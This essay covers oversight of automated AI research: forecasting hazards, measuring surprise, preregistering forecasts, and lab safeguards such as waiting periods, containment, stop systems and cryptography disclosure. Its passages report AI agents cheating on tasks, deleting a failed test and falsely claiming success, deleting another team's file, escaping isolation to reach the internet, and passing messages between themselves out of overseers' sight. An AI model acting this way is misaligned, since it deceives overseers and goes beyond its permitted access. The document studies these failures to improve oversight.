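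Such a screen would still be worth having. At half an hour each, people could review the flagged proposals in about 254 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000. If reviewers always recognise a real hazard, the screen is worthwhile as long as preventing one hazardous result is worth more than about 63 reviews. Cancelling every flagged experiment automatically would be harder to justify, because the laboratory would lose about 500 harmless experiments to stop eight hazardous ones.

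A real screen would probably be less accurate. If the forecaster's ratings are roughly bell-shaped, catching 80% of hazards with 5% false alarms requires an AUC of about 0.96, but the crowds that forecast replications for SCORE reached 0.76. A screen with that AUC would have to flag about 4,380 proposals to catch eight of the ten hazards.

The laboratory would also struggle to measure how well its screen worked. If it knew of ten past hazards and the screen had flagged eight of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Hazards that nobody noticed wouldn't be in the count. The catch rate could fall once agents learn which proposals get through.

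### Small risks in thousands of experiments

If each of n independent experiments has a chance p of some outcome, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 5,000 independent experiments has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A forecaster who rates each experiment 99.9% safe may be perfectly calibrated, even though five will go wrong on average.

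Screening can leave a large risk even when it catches most hazards. Suppose there are five hazards on average, a screen catches 80% of them, and reviewers stop all of those. An average of one still gets through, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, the screen would have to catch about 99.8% of the hazards.

The results of real experiments are correlated, since many agents try variations on the same idea. Suppose the 5,000 experiments fall into 50 families of 100, and all the members of a family turn out the same way. The chance of any hazardous result is then only about 5%, but if one occurs, a hundred occur together. The average number of hazardous results is five whether the experiments are independent or grouped this way, so an overseer who tracks only the average can't tell which situation to prepare for.

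The total number of hazardous results is much easier to forecast than the result of any single experiment. An overseer who knows the rate can be nearly certain that at least one of the 5,000 experiments will go wrong, without knowing which. But learning the rate takes a lot of data. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about 3,000 independent experiments with no hazardous results.

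### Measuring surprise

Forecasts may be more useful after an experiment than before it. If someone records a forecast before each run, a program can compare it with the result and send the least expected results to a person. A common measure of surprise is

surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one.

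| Probability given to the result | Surprise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 3.3 bits |
| 2% | 5.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

Some surprises should happen even when nothing is wrong. If each of 10,000 runs has a true 2% chance of a surprising outcome, about 200 will produce one. An overseer therefore has to set the threshold for flagging a result according to how many results people have time to review.

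Adding up the bits of surprise across many results can reveal problems that no single result would. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 independent runs a 90% chance of success. If the forecasts are calibrated, about ten runs fail and the total surprise averages 47 bits. If 20 fail, the total is 79 bits, and calibrated forecasts would produce a total that high only about one time in 500. Yet each failure scores 3.3 bits, so a rule that sends people only results above 5 bits would flag none of the failures.

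Numerical results need a slightly different measure. If a forecast divides the possible losses into 50 equally likely ranges, every result scores 5.6 bits, even the most ordinary one. A better measure is the probability of a result at least as far from the forecast as the actual one.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) measures surprise by how much a result changes a language model's belief. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, lets an agent test it on real data, and then asks again. It calculates the average belief before the test from the first round of answers, and the average belief afterwards from both rounds combined, adding one imaginary vote for each side in both calculations. The result counts as a surprise if the average crosses 50%. For example, if the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out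 of ten afterwards, the average falls from 9/12 (75%) to 10/22 (45%), so the result counts as a surprise.

The system used this measure to decide which hypotheses to explore next. People with postgraduate science or engineering training then rated the findings that had surprised the model, and 67% surprised them too. When the search instead asked the model directly whether a finding was surprising, only 11% of the findings surprised the raters. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but the gap is large enough to suggest that overseers should record a model's beliefs beforehand instead of asking it afterwards what was surprising.

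The ratings covered only findings that the model had marked as surprising. They can't show how many findings would have surprised people but not the model, which are more worrying for oversight.

A forecaster also has to learn from each result. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) criticises AutoDiscovery for leaving the model's beliefs fixed, which makes it count minor variations on an earlier finding as new surprises. In a large laboratory, one unexpected behaviour could set off hundreds of alerts and make an alert about a different behaviour easy to miss.

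### Discovery, error or broken rule

A surprising result may be a discovery, but it may also come from a programming error or an agent that broke the rules. How suspicious a reviewer should be depends partly on how often the agent cheats. Gray Swan, an AI-testing company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this for 20 models on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, also reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

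Suppose that 1,000 runs produce 10 real large gains and 10 false ones caused by honest errors, and that a quarter of the runs with cheating also produce a false large gain. The cheating rates in this table are Gray Swan's, and the other figures follow from these invented numbers.

| Model | Runs with cheating | False gains from cheating | Share of large gains that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 | 45% |
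| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 10 | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 47 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 157 | 6% |

Nearly half of the surprising gains from the most honest model are real, and errors are the main worry. When a surprising gain comes from the least honest model, a reviewer should look for a broken rule before evaluating the science.

These rates are rough. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Agents may cheat more or less in research than on Gray Swan's tasks. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to find cheating in agents' logs, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

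Cheating doesn't always produce a surprising result. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Anyone who had forecast only whether the agent would free enough space would have seen nothing odd. To reveal side effects like this, a forecast should also cover details such as which files the agent will change and how long the run will take.

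### Recording the forecast first

People easily persuade themselves that they saw a result coming, so forecasts have to be recorded before the run. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* surveyed 12 of its coauthors about its two case studies before sharing any results. They gave a median probability of 30% that the agents would write a paper worth at least a weak acceptance, and the reviewers rejected both papers. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't.

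Nine of the 11 people surveyed expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved nearly every technical problem on their own. Without the survey, people could easily have said afterward that everyone expected these results. Two case studies can't show how well these people forecast in general, but they do show which of the respondents' beliefs about agents were wrong.

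Recording forecasts is less useful if the agent under review writes both the forecast and the report. The agent could make its results look expected by fitting the forecast to the report or the report to the forecast, or by wording the forecast so vaguely that almost any result agrees with it. This needn't be deliberate, since an agent that has learned that unexpected results lead to extra checks might come to describe its results as expected.

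Some evidence suggests that agents' reports are unreliable. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. The agent mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, so someone who read the full log could have caught the false report.

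Some research teams already make such records harder to alter. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), agents proposed and ran experiments, but each experiment's plan had to be final before the team opened the random seeds for its runs. The team stored a hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. A script took every reported number directly from the logs. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps records that the agent can add to but not rewrite, and marks whether each claim is exploratory.

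*LoopTitan* (2026) describes 12 studies by researchers and agents, 11 of them with predictions registered before the results came in. Each run got a record before it joined the queue for a chip, which makes it hard to drop an inconvenient run without anyone noticing. The 482 records include 31 runs that failed or were stopped.

A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed, not that the agent hadn't already tried the experiment on a small scale and seen how it would turn out. In a stronger arrangement, a separate forecaster writes the forecast from the plan, and a program that the agent can't change calculates the result from the logs. The forecaster should also give probabilities for fixed ranges of results, because a vague forecast will then get a poor score. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over ten ranges will score 3.3 bits of surprise whatever the result.

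All of this assumes that the logs are complete. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a collection of documented incidents would be missing any case in which an agent did erase the evidence.

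Other agents can help to read the logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether auditing agents could find false claims. The test used 50 claims from each of three AI research systems, with half of the claims altered to exaggerate the results. In one case, the evidence against a claim was scattered across the logs of several experiments, so how a laboratory organises its records matters as well as whether it keeps them.

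Auditing is much easier when half the claims are false than when few are. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half the claims are false, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only 2% are false, that drops to about 16%, because most of the claims it checks are true. Most flagged proposals turn out to be harmless for the same reason.

### Choosing which findings to check

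If agents write more findings than people can check, forecasts can help rank them. Yearly publications worldwide had already grown from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, according to the Center for Open Science, which expects AI-written research to make evaluation the limiting factor in the growth of knowledge.

A decision market is a prediction market whose prices determine what people do next. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used one to choose which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat (*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*). The 162 traders each had $50 to bet on whether the findings would replicate. They knew the organisers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the remaining 17.

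Ten of the 12 highest-priced findings replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced ones (33%). The groups are so small that the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.188 for the market, 0.202 for a survey of the same people, and 0.249 for always forecasting the base rate. These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because nearly all the retested studies had extreme prices, and the ones traders found hardest to predict were mostly not retested.

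The random picks give traders a reason to bet on every study, as in Hanson's cheaper version of a replication market. Each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, and the organisers multiplied payouts by 8.5, the inverse of that chance, so the average payout matched that of a study certain to be repeated. Random picks would be useful to an overseer even without a market, because a laboratory that checks only the findings its forecaster doubts will never learn how often the trusted ones are wrong.

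The survey's answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the prices, so the survey would have produced a similar order, as in the earlier replication markets.

The choice of test for replication matters more than the choice between a market and a survey. Traders bet on whether each replication would meet the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Holzmeister and colleagues also checked whether the new effect differed significantly from the original one. By that test, six of the highest-priced findings failed but only three of the lowest-priced ones. Large original studies give precise estimates, which are easier to contradict than the estimates from small studies, which are compatible with a wide range of results. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent's reported gain is the right size should therefore ask forecasters about its size.

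Suppose a team can check 100 of an agent's findings, and that forecasts sort them as well as this market did. Checking the least trusted ones would uncover about 67 that fail, compared with 46 for a random sample. But finding the most failures isn't always the right goal, because more work depends on some findings than on others. If a finding has a 20% chance of being false and 50 planned experiments depend on it, checking it protects 10 experiments on average. Checking one with a 70% chance of being false and three experiments depending on it protects about two, so the team should check the more trustworthy finding first.

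Automated forecasts are better suited to ranking a list of findings than to removing findings from it. In the second round of the Center for Open Science's contest, programs' ratings centred around 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and around 0.6 for claims that replicated. The lowest-rated claims also replicated more often than their ratings implied, so a team that discarded them unchecked would have lost some good results.

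### Who should make the forecasts

The easiest forecaster to use is the model that proposed the experiment, because it already has the plan and can forecast thousands of runs in an hour. But if its proposal overlooked a danger, its forecast probably will too. It may also recognise the reasoning as its own and accept it more readily. A fresh copy that sees only the plan avoids some of these problems, but it has the same gaps in knowledge.

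A different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose the laboratory adds a second screen as good as the first, and reviews a proposal if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4% of the hazards (0.2 × 0.2) and flag about 984 of the 10,000 proposals. If the second screen misses 80% of what the first one missed, together they miss 16%, only slightly better than the 20% the first misses alone. Agents from different companies made similar errors when they ranked laboratory experiments, so changing the supplier may not be enough.

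Averaging the forecasts has the same limit, and it can hide a useful warning. If nine copies of one model give a hazard a 1% chance and a different forecaster gives it 40%, the average is 4.9%. An overseer looking for danger would do better to see the highest forecast and the reason for it.

People are slow, needing about 1,667 hours to read 10,000 proposals for ten minutes each, and their forecasts of machine-learning results have been no better than a coin flip on hard pairs of ideas. However, their errors may differ from the models' errors, and people haven't been trained on the agents' own reports. A practical compromise is to have people forecast a random 200 of the proposals, which takes about 33 hours, and to look closely at those where they disagree with the models. A sample that size contains on average only 0.2 of the ten hazardous proposals, so it tests how well the models forecast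 ordinary results but provides almost no evidence about danger.

People also have to read whatever the forecasts flag. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) advises anyone running research with agent swarms to spend part of the budget on agents that check results as they appear, and to plan for their own time. It also advises reporting human assessments separately from agents' reviews.

### Whether better forecasters will arrive in time

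Forecasting tools will probably improve quickly. Records of past experiments make forecasts of new ones much more accurate, and an automated laboratory produces more records every day. Developers also have a financial reason to improve the tools, even if they have no interest in safety, because every correct prediction saves computing time. Wang and colleagues describe an agent, ForeAgent, that predicts which of two solutions will work better before it runs anything, then verifies the choice.

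But better forecasters may come with better researchers, because the same models do both jobs. An agent that can already predict a result has little reason to run the experiment. If the result is yes or no and the agent gives "yes" a probability p, the information it expects to gain is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no experiment is expected to yield 1 bit of information when the predicted probability of a yes is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Agents designed to learn as much as possible will therefore choose experiments near 50%, and AutoDiscovery already searches for results that will change its model's probability estimates. As such agents improve, they stop running the experiments they have learned to predict and move on to harder ones. The accuracy of their forecasts for the experiments they run could therefore stay close to chance even as their knowledge grows.

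This reply is weaker for agents that are trying to raise a score, since they would choose experiments they expect to succeed. It also assumes that the overseer's forecaster has no more information than the agents do. A laboratory could give its forecaster the logs of every team, more time for each forecast, and records of past hazards that the agents never see. The forecaster might then still predict better than the agents, at least for hazards that resemble the ones on record.

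The forecaster also has to improve faster than the amount of research grows. Suppose the screen's miss rate halves in a year, from 20% to 10%, while the number of proposals grows from 10,000 to 40,000 and hazards stay equally common. The screen then misses four hazards instead of two. If its false-alarm rate stays at 5%, reviewers also have about 2,034 flagged proposals to read instead of 508.

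## Safeguards that do not depend on predicting the discovery

Screening will miss some hazardous experiments, so overseers also need safeguards that work when nobody predicted the result. Biologists have faced unexpected hazards for longer than AI researchers have. In 2001, Australian scientists who wanted to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The modified virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, and some vaccinated mice.

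### Listing dangerous results in advance

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. That December, a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the work without the details someone would need to repeat it.

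Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In March, the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, although six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers had been published by the end of June. The dispute began only after the experiments were finished, when the main decision left was who could read the results.

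The US government therefore tried to move the decision earlier. Its 2012 rules covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning useful research that someone could directly misuse. They required a review if a project involved one of 15 listed germs and toxins and people could reasonably anticipate one of seven kinds of result, such as a disease that spreads more easily or a vaccine that stops working. In 2014, the government also paused funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted three years and initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which later got exemptions.

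A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had done so. The deadline passed without a new policy.

These rules depend on people predicting what kind of result a project might produce. That was easy for the H5N1 experiments, because both teams set out to learn whether the virus could become more transmissible. The 2012 rules would probably have missed the mousepox experiment, because it was aimed at infertility and used a virus that wasn't on the list. The 2025 order covers research that achieves a listed outcome as well as research that aims for one, so it also applies to unintended results. But if a project comes under the order only because of an unexpected result, the knowledge already exists by then.

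### Waiting before building on a new model

Anthropic has adopted a safeguard that applies whatever a new model might discover. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing AI development without stopping it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits to commercial pressure, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

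The wait helps only if Anthropic can recognise which models are more capable than earlier ones, and if serious problems appear before the wait ends. Suppose a problem takes 60 days on average to appear, and has the same chance of appearing each day until it does. It would then appear during a 14-day wait about 21% of the time, a 60-day wait 63% of the time and a 90-day wait 78% of the time. If a problem appears in time, nobody has yet used the model to build its successor, and Anthropic can extend the wait.

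However, the wait covers only research aimed at improving AI, so a new model could start looking for weaknesses in encryption on its first day. An experiment meant to make models safer might also reveal how to make them more capable, so the laboratory would again have to classify projects by the results it expects.

People disagree about how much time such a wait would gain. Häggström, who wants companies to stop development altogether, calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would add up to 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives smaller figures for the same wait.

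| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

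One reason the delays are shorter than Häggström's is that the previous model keeps working during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the research back by

w × (1 − 1/s)

The safeguard, a 14-day wait for each new model, delays research more when the models bring larger speedups. If each model makes research 20% faster, the wait delays it by 2.3 days per generation, or 14 days over six generations. If each model doubles the speed of research, the delay is seven days per generation, or 42 days in total.

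Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues in the meantime, so training will start later but with better methods. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. Lifland and Amodei could both be right, since a delay can cost a company a lot of money and still have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

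### Reviewing each stage and stopping runs

OpenAI puts more weight on containing models and being able to stop them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, as the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Research models train without internet access. Once employees use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well.

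Such a review partly depends on foresight, because reviewers can test only for problems that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says it is hard to be as rigorous about AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

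Containment depends less on predicting what an agent will discover, because a sealed environment holds the agent whether it has found a better training method or a way to deceive its monitors. But the engineers have to anticipate every way out. In July, OpenAI models broke out of isolation during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left one another messages in an internal software package service, which they also used to reach the internet. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to look for other ways out.

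In another escape, on 20 September, an agent found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that stopping the work took two and a half hours.

OpenAI has since described a system that can stop any research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system fails. In the September case, most of the delay came after a person had started looking, so a faster way to stop the job would have helped only if the decision had been quick too. OpenAI now stops a job without waiting for that decision in one situation, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Internet access is easy to define in advance, but a rule that stops a job when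 an agent has found something dangerous would be much harder to write.

These measures use computing power and delay training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI, like other companies, may be reluctant to accept such overhead and delays for an alarm that could be false.

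Stopping an agent also does nothing about a dangerous result that people have already read.

### The weaknesses in encryption

In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that protect private data. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies and the government had been discussing this privately since the summer.

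The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. It made the request some weeks before the news came out in early December, and before rumours began online that Anthropic had broken a major encryption method such as RSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

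On 5 December, the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A list of dangerous results would have included broken encryption, because everyone knows why encryption matters, but people failed to predict how soon AI would make progress towards breaking it. A ban on the topic would have covered this research, though it might not cover a faster attack that comes out of work in pure mathematics. Anthropic's waiting period would not have applied, since the research was not aimed at improving AI.

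The companies decided what to do after they saw the results, which requires no forecast. Anthropic published its finding about the elliptic-curve seeds, which made a backdoor less plausible, but restricted information about the weaknesses. This approach works only if someone recognises that a result is dangerous and reports it. When thousands of agents are running, one could record such a result in a log that nobody reads.

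Restricting access gains time, but other people may find the same weakness. Suppose five groups are looking for an undiscovered weakness, and each would need three years on average to find it. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − e^(−5/3), or 81%. If two of the groups pause, the chance falls only to 63%. The pause also has a downside for the public if those two were the ones that would have told the government. A pause gains much more time if the two are far ahead of everyone else, as OpenAI and Anthropic may be.

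The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Three companies reported progress at about the same time, which supports her argument, although their models may have similar strengths.

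There is also a practical reason to keep looking for weaknesses in encryption, because the same work tests the methods meant to replace it. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are speeding up their move to post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Those methods also rely on mathematical problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be, and AI refuted several assumptions of that kind in October.

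Replacing encryption is slow, however. The maker of ordinary software can often fix a flaw within weeks, and Google's security researchers usually give companies 90 days before publishing the flaws they find. By contrast, in 2024 the US standards agency proposed retiring the older encryption methods by 2035. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a method is broken, and no later upgrade will protect those messages. So defenders need an early warning, but a detailed one would help attackers too. The NSA therefore urged organisations to upgrade but did not reveal the weaknesses.

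### Limits before the research or a fast response after it

The strongest advocates of limits think that not knowing what the research will find is a reason to stop. Häggström compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little isn't enough. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. He also prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that block a model once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. A cap requires no forecast, because it limits harmless and hazardous experiments alike. Halving the number of experiments should roughly halve both the hazards and the useful results.

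People who favour a fast response want to use new capabilities to fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI could give defenders an advantage. A long pause could waste that advantage if attackers elsewhere kept improving. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

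Much of this disagreement is about whether defenders could repair the damage in time. If they can fix a weakness in a month and rivals would need a year to find it, telling the defenders quickly is clearly better than stopping the research. If the fix takes ten years, disclosure alone won't protect people, and delaying the research is more useful. For an AI system that escapes human control, there may be no fix to distribute. The case for limiting research that makes AI systems more capable is therefore stronger than the case for limiting most encryption research.

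The two sides also disagree about what other countries would do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and accepts that America's lead over China is too short to allow them, but he concludes that this makes an agreement with China more urgent. If an agreement is impossible, he wants development to resume as slowly as it can without losing to China.

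Someone also has to decide which research to limit. VandeHei's article, reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice (2026), reports that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Lifland quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block dangerous training, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Secrecy has an advantage in cryptography, where even naming the restricted research could tell attackers where to look. But it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking whether the agency has stopped the right work.
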